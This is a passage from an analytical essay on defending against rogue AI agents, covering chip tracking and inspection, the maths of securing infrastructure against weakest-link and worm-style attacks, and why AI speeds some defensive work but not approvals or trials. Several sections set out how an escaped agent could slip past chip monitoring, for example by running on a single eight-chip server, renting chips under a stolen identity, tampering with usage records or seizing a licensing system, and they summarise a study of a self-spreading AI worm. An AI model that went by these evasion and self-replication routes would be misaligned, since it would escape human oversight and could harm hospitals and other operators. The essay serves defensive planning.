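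Nvidia already has a tool that reports location, Fleet Intelligence, which customers install themselves. It covers more than 100,000 chips. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for companies outside the United States that rent out AI chips, but it gave no starting date. The tool supports three generations of chips, but according to Nvidia's technical description, only the two newest, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, can also prove cryptographically that they are genuine and that their configuration is unaltered. In two years, smugglers took more than four times as many chips into China as the tool now covers.

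The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025, would go further by requiring checks on advanced chips sold abroad. An early version, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), let companies choose among on-site audits, certificates from US firms that control the chips, and timed signals. The Semiconductor Industry Association called such tracking "potentially infeasible", but Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Representative Bill Foster that it could be done, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

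On the day of Huang's testimony, the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century (Faisal (2026), *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The act is likely to become law. But it covers only exports, and nearly three quarters of the world's recent AI computing capacity is inside the United States. Covering only exports makes sense for catching smugglers, but it leaves a very large gap if the concern is a rogue agent.

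### Sending in inspectors

Unlike a timed signal, an inspection can show how many machines are on site, whether their serial numbers match the register and how the chips are connected. The connections matter because training a large model requires very fast links between chips. Inspectors can find large sites without the owner's help. A data centre with 100,000 advanced chips draws well over 100 megawatts, as much as a small city, and its buildings and cooling equipment are visible in satellite images.

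Nvidia checks some customers' sites after delivery, and US officials carry out their own inspections abroad. The case of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, shows that such checks can be useful but slow. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified that he learned in 2024 of a government investigation into whether Megaspeed was diverting chips. When Nvidia inspected the company itself, Megaspeed seemed reluctant to let it examine some of the boxes. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and 18 months later investigators were still working out where the chips went.

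An international halt to advanced AI development would need much more intrusive inspections, because rival governments would have to convince one another that they weren't training in secret. In 2025 Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that advocates such a halt, published a draft treaty that would monitor every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips and ban training runs above a fixed amount of computation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, published the same year by Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to check compliance, so if one fails, another may still catch a violation. The methods include security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes that protect whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues add that engineers have yet to build or seriously test much of this technology.

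### Chips that report or limit their own use

The hardest layer to build is a chip that records what it computes. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer gives inspectors a record of the whole training run. The inspectors pick some chips, repeat small parts of the training, and check whether the results match the fingerprints. A developer who had secretly trained another model would have to explain fingerprints that match no declared run.

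Other designs limit what a chip can do. In 2024, Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND described "offline licensing", in which each licence lets a chip perform a set amount of computation before its owner must obtain another. In their "fixed set" design, a chip can communicate at high speed only with a small group of other chips, so nobody can combine thousands of chips for a training run. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes geofencing, which changes how a chip behaves outside a permitted area.

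Aarne, Fist and Withers argued in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) that many chips already contain much of the necessary technology. Phones, for example, refuse to run software without the right signature. But a government-level opponent who owns the chip can open it up and attack it for months, and much weaker opponents have already defeated a restriction on Nvidia's chips. In February 2021 Nvidia began selling a gaming chip that roughly halved its speed when it detected cryptocurrency mining. A month later Nvidia accidentally released software that removed the limit, and by May 2022 miners had a program that removed it on most such chips.

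The following estimates are rough and are measured from December 2026. The shortest is based on Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, which presents export checks that governments could introduce in about a year.

| Layer | In use now | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Register | Companies' own sales records | 1–2 years for new chips |
| Location checks | Fleet Intelligence, on over 100,000 chips | About 1 year once the law requires them |
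| Inspections | Some sites, mostly to enforce export controls | 1–2 years in cooperative countries, longer between rivals |
| Self-limiting chips | Proof of identity and configuration only | 2–3 years to design, then years to replace older chips |

### How quickly new chips outnumber old ones

If monitoring depends on features that only new chips have, it takes time to matter even after the first of them goes on sale. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which means it doubles every nine months. Suppose the installed total grows equally fast, every new chip is monitored from today, and nobody adds monitoring to the old ones. After t months, the unmonitored share of the total is

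2^(−t/9).

The table also shows a leakier scheme, in which a tenth of all new capacity escapes monitoring.

| Months | Unmonitored share, no leaks | Unmonitored share, one tenth leaks | Unmonitored capacity with leaks, compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7 | 70 percent | 73 percent | 1.04 times |
| 9 | 50 percent | 55 percent | 1.1 times |
| 18 | 25 percent | 33 percent | 1.3 times |
| 36 | 6 percent | 16 percent | 2.5 times |

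In 4.7 months, the length of the first Glasswing partners' head start, monitoring would reach less than a third of the world's capacity. After three years it would reach 94 percent, but the old chips would still be there, and in the leaky scheme the amount of unmonitored capacity would have more than doubled even as its share fell. Whether an agent could get the number of chips it needs depends on that amount rather than the share.

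Old chips also become more useful as models improve. GLM-5.3 is similar to Mythos at finding flaws, but it is one twenty-fifth of the size that Nathan Lambert had assumed for such a model. Hardware that could hold one model of the size he assumed could therefore hold about 25 copies of GLM-5.3.

If monitoring starts a year from now rather than now, 2.5 times as much computing capacity will go unmonitored until those chips wear out. A firmware update could add location checks to many existing chips much sooner, provided that their owners install it, but it can't add features that need new circuits.

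Some chips will almost certainly escape monitoring. Feldgoise doesn't expect any system to stop smuggling completely. Nvidia's tool doesn't cover Google's AI chips, and Broadcom, which supplies them, doubled its shipments of them, measured by computing capacity, in a single quarter of 2026. Huawei designs its own chips and, according to CSIS, allegedly obtained more than 2 million from TSMC through front companies. A worldwide scheme would need China's cooperation, because Chinese chipmakers have no reason to add monitoring that serves only American export policy. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that people will get around any single point of control.

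### A training run is easier to catch than a loose copy

Suppose a country has a million registered chips and someone secretly uses 10,000 of them, or 1 percent, to train a new model. Inspectors pick chips at random and can always tell when a chip is part of the secret run. If they examine n chips, the chance that they find at least one is about

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

With only 300 chips examined, the chance is 95 percent. A large training run also lasts for weeks, so they can try again.

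Suppose an agent has copied itself onto a single server with eight chips. Inspectors would have to examine about 312,000 chips to have the same 95 percent chance of finding one of those eight, and the agent could move during the inspection.

A capable model can run on eight chips. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, which take up 320 gigabytes at one byte each, and the eight H100 chips in a standard server have 640 gigabytes of memory. Such a server would fall below the limit of 16 H100s in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. Compressed further to half a byte per parameter, the model would need about 160 gigabytes, and some desktop computers on sale today have more memory than that. The model would run slowly on them, but no proposed register covers such machines.

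An agent can also use chips that are where they should be. It may break into a legitimate data centre, as a model did at Hugging Face, or it may already be running inside its developer's own. A location check would not detect either case. The operator has a better chance of noticing, because it could see unexplained use of computing time, but only if the agent hasn't tampered with the records.

A rogue agent could also rent chips. At the December hearing, Senator Tim Scott cited reports that Chinese developers remotely use advanced chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). In November the US Commerce Department began to require licences for exports of advanced chips to those three countries and to Indonesia and Brazil, to keep restricted customers from using the chips over the internet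 (Martin (2026), *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Requiring rental companies to verify their customers could also hinder an agent, although one with a stolen identity and enough money might pass the check.

Chip monitoring works best before a dangerous model exists, or when an escaped one tries to expand. It could miss an agent running on a single server, which can still attack a hospital. But to train a stronger successor or run tens of thousands of copies at once, the agent would need so many chips that inspectors, power companies and rental firms could notice.

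### Who watches the chips, and who could switch them off

Critics of the Chip Security Act doubt that tracking would be useful or trustworthy. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale and that a chip's location means little without context. A chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Nvidia's private assurances weaken the objection about feasibility, at least for periodic checks, but the objection about context is right, because officials would still have to investigate who was using the chip.

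Another objection is that a mandate could weaken trust in American technology. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* warns that it would look like growing US government control over AI hardware and raise doubts about the hardware's privacy. Foreign buyers worry about this. China's cybersecurity regulator summoned Nvidia for questioning over verification functions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*. If enough customers switched to non-American suppliers, the law would reduce the share of the world's chips that anyone monitors.

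Supporters reply that the act requires very little. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* cites a clause under which the act may not be read as requiring a kill switch or geofencing. According to a companion page from the same group, companies would prove where their chips are, so the government wouldn't track them itself, and sites without an internet connection could use audits. This is a good answer for location checks, because a data centre's position to within 20 miles is seldom a secret and reveals nothing about the people whose data the chips process.

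The answer doesn't apply to the more ambitious layers. A chip that reports its work could expose a hospital's patient records or a company's unreleased model, unless the report contained only fingerprints that reveal nothing else. A chip that needs a licence gives the issuer power over everyone who depends on AI. A government could use that power to shut down a critic's service or force another country to concede in a trade dispute. Baker and colleagues accept that verification needs safeguards against abuse and the concentration of power. Possible safeguards include requiring several governments to approve any shutdown and letting outsiders examine the monitoring software. Both would make abuse harder, but requiring several approvals would also slow the response to a real emergency.

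Monitoring small machines would be much worse for privacy than monitoring large clusters. Large clusters belong to a limited number of companies and governments, so a rule that covers only them doesn't affect ordinary people's computers. Officials would have to watch what people run at home to find an agent on a single server or desktop, and they would probably still miss some agents. Remote shutdown also creates a new target, because an agent that took over the licensing system could switch off the defenders' chips.

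## How much has to be secured

Inspectors would probably never find every copy of a rogue agent, and some machines never get a patch. How much these gaps matter depends on how many successes an attacker needs. If one success is enough, defenders have to protect nearly everything, which could take longer than any head start has lasted so far. If the attacker needs many at the same time, defenders can finish much sooner.

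### When one break-in is enough

Attackers in cyberspace have traditionally had the advantage of needing only one success, according to CNAS (2025), a US think tank. If an attacker tries n targets and succeeds at each with probability p, the chance of at least one success has the same form as the inspectors' chance of catching a secret training run:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If an attack campaign has a 0.1 percent chance of breaking into each of 1,000 critical operators, it has a 63 percent chance of breaking into at least one. Over three such campaigns, that chance rises to 95 percent. To keep it to 5 percent in a single campaign, defenders would have to cut the chance at each operator to about 0.005 percent.

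Defenders could do this by making every operator twenty times as secure, by reducing the number of places where a break-in would be catastrophic from 1,000 to about 50, or by adding a second barrier. If an attacker has to get past two independent barriers, and each fails 0.7 percent of the time, both fail about 0.005 percent of the time.

Good average security doesn't help much if a few operators are much less secure than the rest. Suppose 990 of the 1,000 operators reduce their chance of a break-in to 0.005 percent, but the other ten still have a 5 percent chance each. The chance of at least one break-in is then 43 percent, almost all of it because of those ten.

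The formula assumes that break-ins are independent, but they often aren't, because many organisations use the same software. AI models are another shared component, and a weakness in one model can affect every agent built on it. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) examined 15 academic designs for AI trading systems and found that 12 ran on models from the GPT-4 family.

Shared weaknesses make it less likely that any operator is broken into, but more likely that many are broken into at once. Suppose the 1,000 operators depend on ten suppliers, with 100 operators each, and an attacker can get in only through a supplier. If each supplier has a 0.1 percent chance of being breached, the chance of any break-in is only 1 percent, but a break-in compromises 100 operators at once.

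The weakest-link formula fits threats where one successful attack does most of the damage, such as the release of a contagious virus or the theft of a frontier model's weights. It also fits DNA screening and cryptography, since one company that doesn't screen or one forgotten key can be enough for an attacker to succeed. With early warning systems, the same logic favors the defenders, since only one laboratory has to notice the new virus. The formula doesn't fit an attack on a single small waterworks, which would be serious for one town but not for a country.

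### When an attack has to spread

A computer worm copies itself from one machine to the next, so its damage depends on how far it gets. As with a virus, let R be the number of others that each infected machine infects when nobody is protected. If a share c of machines is immune, the number falls to R × (1 − c). The outbreak dies out once this is below one, which happens when

c > 1 − 1/R.

*AgentWorm* (2026) gives example values for a worm that spreads through messages between AI agents. If each agent has five contacts, R, the average number of agents that one infected agent infects in a single round of messages, is 2.0 for the most resistant model and 4.2 for a very compliant one. Defenders would have to protect 50 percent of the agents for the first and 76 percent for the second. The real thresholds would be higher, because an agent that stays infected for many rounds infects more agents.

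Faster clean-up can therefore replace some of the coverage. If defenders halve how long a machine stays infected, R falls from 4.2 to 2.1, and the coverage they need falls from 76 to 52 percent. But people may be too slow to speed up the clean-up. In 2003, the Slammer worm took about ten minutes to infect most of the machines it could reach.

AI makes immunity harder to achieve. Older worms used a fixed set of flaws, so patching those flaws stopped them. The worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) works out a separate attack for each machine. It runs an open-weight model on a single graphics chip and installs another copy of the model on each machine it takes over that has such a chip. In 15 week-long runs on an isolated network of 33 machines, it copied itself without human help to an average of 20.4 machines, or 62 percent. It also read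 public warnings about three flaws published after the model's training and exploited those flaws.

The researchers had planted common weaknesses on the machines, so the 62 percent figure is weak evidence about a well-run network. More importantly, patching one flaw no longer protects a machine if the worm can use others. Suppose a worm can use any of five flaws, and owners have patched each of them on 90 percent of machines, independently of the others. Only 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, of machines are then immune. To make 76 percent immune, owners would have to patch each flaw on almost 95 percent of machines.

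### Protecting the best-connected machines first

The threshold formula also assumes that all machines have about the same number of connections. On the internet, most have few and some have a great many. *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, by Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, showed that in very large networks like this, an infection can persist however slowly it spreads. They were trying to explain why computer viruses of the late 1990s survived for 6 to 14 months, although antivirus software against them was usually available within days or weeks.

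In their model, cleaned machines can catch the infection again. If k is a machine's number of links and λ is the rate of infection along each link, relative to the rate of clean-up, then

R = λ × (average of k²) / (average of k).

Squaring k gives the best-connected machines disproportionate weight. Suppose 99 machines in 100 have 4 links, one has 400, and λ is 0.25. R is then about 51, and defenders who protect machines at random have to cover 98 percent of them to stop the infection. If they protect only the 1 percent with 400 links, R for the remaining machines falls to about 0.6 and the infection dies out.

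Simulations show the same pattern less starkly. In Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's *Immunization of complex networks*, protecting about 38 percent of machines at random was enough to stop an infection in an evenly connected network. In an uneven one, random protection didn't stop it even at very high coverage, but protecting the best-connected 16 percent did. In the paper's simulation on a real map of the internet with 6,313 nodes, protecting a quarter of the nodes at random cut the infection by less than half, while protecting a small number of the best-connected ones nearly eliminated it.

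Real networks are finite, so they do have a threshold, but it can be very low. *Epidemic dynamics in finite size scale-free networks* reports that assuming connections are evenly distributed when they are not seriously overestimates the threshold, even in fairly small networks. A planner who relied on the simple formula would stop securing systems too early.

In practice, nobody has a complete map of who connects to whom. *Immunization of Real Complex Communication Networks* calls it extremely unrealistic to single out the best-connected nodes in large networks without central organisation. *Percolation on complex networks* (2021) reviews a partial solution, which is to pick nodes in a way that favours well-connected ones without a map. For example, defenders can choose a machine at random and protect a random neighbour of it. In the example above, a random machine has a 1 percent chance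 of being one of those with 400 links, but a random neighbour has a 50 percent chance. A government could do something similar by asking a sample of hospitals which companies have remote access to their systems. The companies with the most customers would be named repeatedly.

### When the attacker needs many successes at once

To take over a country or keep it from functioning, an agent would have to disable many organisations and stop them from recovering. Suppose a country has 20 regional grid operators and can manage with at least 11 working. The table compares the chance that at least one operator is disabled with the chance that ten or more are disabled at once, if the break-ins are independent.

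| Chance of a break-in at each operator | At least 1 of 20 falls | At least 10 of 20 fall |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | over 99.9 percent | 59 percent |
| 30 percent | 99.9 percent | 4.8 percent |
| 20 percent | 98.8 percent | 0.3 percent |
| 10 percent | 88 percent | 0.0007 percent |

Cutting the chance of a break-in at each operator from 50 to 30 percent does almost nothing to reduce the chance that at least one is breached, but it makes a national collapse twelve times less likely. Mediocre protection can therefore be very useful against this kind of attack.

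The benefit depends heavily on whether the operators' defenses fail independently. If there is a 1 percent chance that all 20 operators share a flaw the agent can use, the chance of collapse is at least 1 percent, however well each operator is otherwise secured. Using different software at different operators then helps more than further patching, although it means maintaining more programs.

Backups help because the operators have to be down at the same time. If an agent disables a operators a day and each needs D days to recover, the number down at once settles at about

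a × D.

With two attacks a day and a recovery time of 14 days, 28 organisations are down at any time. If they can restore their systems in two days, only four are down. Fast recovery works only if operators have offline backups that the agent can't reach and can fix the vulnerability it used before they reconnect.

Isolation also limits the damage an agent can do with one successful attack. Steffenson, in *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*, recommends that operators identify the functions that must not fail and make the worst failures impossible to cause by digital means. Steffenson works at Idaho National Laboratory, which has promoted this approach for more than a decade. A mechanical valve that opens when the pressure gets too high still works after an agent has taken over the control room. Redesigning a plant takes longer than installing a patch, but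 the protection remains effective when a better model comes out.

### Grids, banks, cloud providers and nuclear weapons

Real systems often combine these structures, and the right one depends on the harm in question.

Most parts of a power grid matter little individually. When the US energy regulator, FERC, approved an earlier standard, its acting chairman said that the vast majority of the assets it oversees count as "low-impact", according to Utility Dive. But a coordinated attack on many of them could affect a whole interconnection, one of the few large regions into which the North American grid is divided. For this reason, FERC (2026) approved further rules for these systems in March 2026, requiring operators to authenticate remote users, protect login details in transit and detect malicious communications. These measures are basic, but they could make a large difference against an attack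 that has to compromise many systems.

Manual control adds resilience. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. Crews restored it within about six hours by going to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. A grid whose staff can no longer do this has lost a backup, even if its software is better.

Banks can recover from many break-ins because they keep records of every transaction and can reverse some of them. But a financial shock can spread without any further hacking. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* describes how a compromised trading agent's sales lower a price, which gives uncompromised agents good reason to sell too. Halting trading would stop the shock from spreading, but patching the other agents wouldn't.

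Many services depend on a few cloud providers, which leaves far fewer targets to secure. The retired admiral Mark Montgomery (2026) told a House subcommittee that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 63 percent of the market. In October 2025, a fault in one Amazon region disrupted payment services, an airline, phone companies and banks. It lasted less than a day and may have cost billions of dollars. In March 2026, an Iranian drone strike on an Amazon data centre left millions of people in Dubai and Abu Dhabi unable to use transport, food delivery and financial services.

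Three providers are much easier to secure than 1,000 separate companies. If each provider has a 0.1 percent chance of a serious break-in, the chance of a break-in at one or more of the three is about 0.3 percent. But a hospital that keeps both its records and its backups with one provider loses both if that provider is broken into.

A single unauthorised nuclear launch would be a catastrophe, so the command system has to meet the weakest-link standard. The opposite danger is that an agent could prevent a country from retaliating. To do so, it would have to disable the country's submarines, missile silos and bombers at nearly the same time, which is hard because they are so different. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), who work at the US nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, recommend preparing a wide range of weapons that don't share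 the same weaknesses. They acknowledge that this could start an arms race. Adding more kinds of weapon would also create more systems that could each allow an unauthorised launch, and it couldn't be done within a head start, because even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade.

### Organisations that lag behind

Many organisations fall far short of the standards these calculations require. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) calls them "trailing-edge organizations", which rely on old software, have few security staff and are slow to patch. British government figures suggest these weaknesses are common. Only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40 percent used two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password.

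A large company can have the same problem. In March 2017, the US credit reporting company Equifax learned of a serious flaw and patched its systems within days, except for one old application. Attackers got in through that application in May and copied records on about 148 million people. Equifax took 76 days to notice the break-in. An earlier audit had recommended automatic patching and a complete inventory of the company's systems, but Equifax hadn't acted on it.

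Murphy and Stone think most lagging organisations have escaped serious attacks because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. A small firm that would yield $2,000 isn't worth a week of an expert's time, but it may well be worth an automated attempt, since Kimi K3.1 Pro's successful attacks on a simulated company cost about $42 each. A rogue agent may not even want money. Guan and colleagues' worm ran more copies of itself on the machines it took over, so it could spread without paying for computing power.

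Lagging organisations therefore matter even if their own work isn't critical, because a rogue agent that breaks into one gains computing power and a route to its customers and suppliers. Countries can lag too. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that the benefits of defensive AI go to those who can get, afford and operate the best systems. Price, poor infrastructure or another government's export decision could leave a country's defenders without those systems while its attackers use frontier models.

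Efforts to help are small compared with the number of organisations that need help. In June 2026, Anthropic invited US states and other government agencies to join a cyber defence group limited to 100 members (GovTech, *Anthropic Offers States $100K in Credits to Test Mythos*, 2026). In the United States, community water systems alone number about 50,000. DEF CON Franklin, a volunteer initiative, wants to pay security companies to protect rural ones. It is seeking charitable grants, but its founder thinks the federal government will ultimately have to step in (Geller, *Civil-society initiative will pay cybersecurity vendors to protect rural water systems*, 2026).

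### Whether a short list is enough

Since defenders can't reach everyone during a head start, they could begin with the organisations that matter most. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes giving "keystone defenders" access to AI models with advanced hacking skills first. These are organisations that many others depend on and that can put new tools to use quickly, such as Microsoft, the Linux developers and the large cloud providers. Windows runs on 73 percent of desktop computers and Linux on 63 percent of servers, so when their developers fix a flaw, millions of owners don't have to find it themselves.

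The report treats power companies and similar operators separately, because they are critical but often can't use such tools. Their control systems may be decades old and cut off from outside networks, safety standards require extensive paperwork for changes, and few staff know much about AI. The report suggests working through the companies that supply and monitor the operators' equipment. It also recommends looking for bad settings before flaws in the product, since settings are often quicker to fix. For example, the attackers who shut down the Colonial fuel pipeline in 2021 got in through remote access that lacked two-factor authentication.

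The US government has begun its own list of "systemically important entities". CISA's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* describes these as entities whose failure could cause cascading damage across the country. Federal agencies are to use the list to set priorities.

The main objection is that every organisation on the list depends on others. In an attack discovered in 2020, hackers hid malicious code in an update to network management software made by SolarWinds. The update reached about 18,000 organisations, including government agencies. Few people would have put SolarWinds on a short list of critical companies before the attack.

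How long the list gets depends on how much the suppliers overlap. Suppose it starts with 100 organisations, each of which relies on ten suppliers, and each supplier relies on ten more. Without any overlap, the list grows to

100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,100.

If eight of every ten suppliers are already on the list, each organisation adds only two, and the total is 100 + 200 + 400 = 700. The concentration of the cloud market suggests the overlap is large for general services. It is probably much smaller for specialised equipment, where a single firm may maintain the pumps of a few dozen waterworks.

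Someone also has to find these dependencies, which in the United States would largely be CISA's job. But Montgomery testified that the agency was working at less than half its capacity and that 40 percent of posts in key areas were vacant. The president's 2027 budget proposes a further cut of $707 million.

Protecting the companies on the list won't fully protect their customers either. Murphy and Stone point out that customers also run their own software and set up their own systems. Relying on a few companies can also create new ways for many customers to fail at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines and stopped flights and bank services around the world.

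A short list of organisations is still the best place to start, because they can act fastest and their work protects others. But the work should continue after the list is finished. If an attack needs many successes, the thousands of small operators left off the list could together matter as much as the large ones.

### How much time a lower target saves

If owners protect half of the remaining unprotected machines every 30 days, as in the earlier patching example, the buildout time depends heavily on the structure of the threat. The table assumes that attacks succeed against every unprotected target and no protected one.

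| Goal | Coverage needed | Time | Time if 9 percent never get protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a worm with R = 2 | 50 percent | 30 days | 35 days |
| Keep the chance of losing 10 of 20 operators below 5 percent | 70 percent | 52 days | 63 days |
| Stop a worm with R = 4.2 | 76 percent | 62 days | 79 days |
| Keep the chance of losing any of 1,000 operators to 5 percent | 99.995 percent | 428 days | never |

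The first Glasswing partners had a head start of 143 days. Defenders who need 76 percent coverage would have 81 of those days left to find the flaw and write the patch, while those who need 99.995 percent would finish more than nine months after the head start ended. A lower target shortens slower measures, such as replacing equipment, by the same proportion.

With 100 critical operators instead of 1,000, the last goal in the table still takes 328 days. Most of the benefit of a shorter list comes from choosing operators who work faster. If the 100 can halve the number of their unprotected machines every five days, they reach that goal in 55 days.

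Defenders can accept a lower target only if society can cope with the attacks that get through, and nobody has a good measure of how well it can. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting indicators of vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity. Vulnerability covers the conditions that expose a country to harm, such as reliance on digital services. Coping capacity covers the means to respond right after a shock, including emergency services and medical stockpiles. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, such as training security staff and screening DNA orders.

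An assessment of Australia's resilience using public data found specific gaps, for instance in stockpiles for health emergencies. But it couldn't establish whether Australia was resilient enough, because there is no agreed standard to compare it with and many of the available figures only rank countries against one another. A country can rank near the top and still be unable to withstand an attack.

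Based on the models, a regulator could take more direct measurements. It could time grid operators and hospitals as they rebuild an important system from backups, or disconnect a control room for a day to see whether the staff can run the plant by hand. The recovery times would show how many simultaneous failures a country should expect at a given rate of attack, though officials would still have to decide how many it could bear.

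## Which steps AI can shorten and which it cannot

AI can speed up only some of defenders' work. Suppose a hospital group has a 24-month security project, with 18 months of analysis and coding and 6 months of approval and installation. If AI does the analysis and coding ten times as fast, that part takes 1.8 months and the whole project takes 7.8. Even if AI did that part instantly, the project would take 6 months.

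This is Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the point about parallel processors in 1967. If a project takes time T, and AI does a share a of the work k times as fast, the new duration is

T × (1 − a + a/k).

However large k becomes, the duration can't fall below T × (1 − a).

| Speed-up of analysis and coding | Project duration | Share spent on approval and installation |
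|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | 25 percent |
| 2-fold | 15 months | 40 percent |
| 10-fold | 7.8 months | 77 percent |
| 100-fold | 6.2 months | 97 percent |

Once AI has made the steps it can shorten ten times as fast, even perfect AI could save only another 1.8 months, whereas halving the time for approval and installation would save 3. Installation also limits how much AI could shorten the PHP2Shell repair, where releasing a fix took 71 days and installing it on 95 percent of machines took an estimated 130. Releasing the fix ten times as fast would cut the total from 201 days to 137, while installing it three times as fast would cut it to 114.

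The formula assumes that each step starts only when the one before it ends. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on chip design, points out that steps often overlap in practice. Suppose approval takes four of the hospital group's last six months and installation takes two. If approval could start on the project's first day, the project would take 20 months without AI and 6 with it. But faster work can also save no time if the next step has a fixed date. A hospital that installs updates on the first Sunday of each month will install a patch on the same day whether it was ready two weeks or two days before.

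AI can also get more work done without shortening any single project. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies Amdahl's formula to human judgement, notes that AI agents can take on more routine problems in the same time. A security team that used to handle one hospital might then handle several, even if each hospital still waits six months.

The steps in the seven defensive projects fall into four groups:

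| How AI affects the step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Already much faster | Searching for flaws, coding, designing a vaccine, analysing sewage data |
| Faster if people accept less checking | Reviewing flaw reports, testing patches before installation |
| Limited by physical processes | Making respirators, replacing old scanners and security chips, human trials |
| Limited by consent | Budgets, DNA screening laws, the pandemic agreement, inspections between rivals |

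### Work that a computer can check

AI has sped up searching and coding the most. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude made more than 800 fixes in April that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code three times faster. Less than a year later, Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

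The gain on a whole job is smaller. In a poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Defenders should plan with a similar figure, because their jobs also include deciding what to work on and whether to trust the result.

AI can speed up work on code more easily because a computer can run the code and measure the result at once. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) applies the same reasoning to science and predicts that formal and theoretical fields will speed up first. Other fields have to wait for experiments.

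### Checks that people could skip

People can speed up a review by reading less of the material or by letting another model read it. This saves time immediately, but the resulting mistakes may not appear until much later. At Anthropic, Claude began producing more code than engineers could review, so Claude now also checks every proposed change. In a test on old code, this AI reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the claude.ai website. Anthropic's engineers had missed those bugs, so the reviewer is a valuable addition to other checks, but it would have missed too many to replace them safely.

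Testing is hard to shorten for a similar reason. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the developer's tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which pointed to the diagnosis in old records but was no help with a new patient. An AI system that detects break-ins could fail in the same way if its developers tested it only on records of attacks that staff had already noticed.

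*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) calls verification the ultimate weak link, because even if AI automates 99 percent of the execution, the remaining 1 percent of human oversight delays the whole process. But if oversight took 1 percent of the original time and everything else became instant, the 24-month project would take only about a week. Oversight would limit the speedup much more if checking took a quarter of the original time, or if faster production gave people more to check.

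### Factories and human trials

Drug development shows how much a slow physical step can limit the time AI saves. The studies needed before human trials used to take three to five years, and AI has cut that to 14 to 18 months, according to *Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Biotech Drug Discovery and Product Development*. But the three phases of human trials for a cancer drug take an average of 10.8 years, according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*. If AI cuts the earlier studies from four years to 16 months and the trials take as long as before, the total falls from 14.8 years to 12.1, or by 18 percent.

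AI may also improve the odds that a trial succeeds. ProMarket reports an analysis of about two dozen AI-discovered molecules, which passed the first phase, a safety test, 80 to 90 percent of the time, compared with the usual rate of about half. In the second phase, which tests whether the drug works, they succeeded about 40 percent of the time, like other drugs. At these rates, a candidate's chance of passing both phases rises from about 20 percent to 34, so a company needs to try about three candidates rather than five to get one through. Each trial still takes as long as before. The improvement may not be due to AI, since critics cited in the cancer review note that most AI projects work on well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely.

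Rentosertib, a drug for a lung disease, is the best-known success and fits this pattern. It went from an AI-identified target to a candidate molecule in about 18 months and to its first human study within 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery and Development*. Its first randomised trial in patients, published in 2025, found signs that it works.

Part of a trial's length doesn't depend on biology. AI could speed up recruitment, for example, by searching health records for suitable patients. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) predicts that companies will ask for shorter or smaller trials, and sometimes for no traditional test of effectiveness. Regulators who agreed would save time by accepting less evidence. That might be the right decision in a severe pandemic, but a volunteer's body would still need weeks to respond to a vaccine.

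Factories have similar limits. AI can help design a respirator plant, but someone has to build it and deliver the materials. Capable robots could eventually ease these limits, and Anthropic expects them to follow fairly soon if AI learns to build its own successors. But a government can't count on them for an order it places now.

### Budgets, laws and treaties

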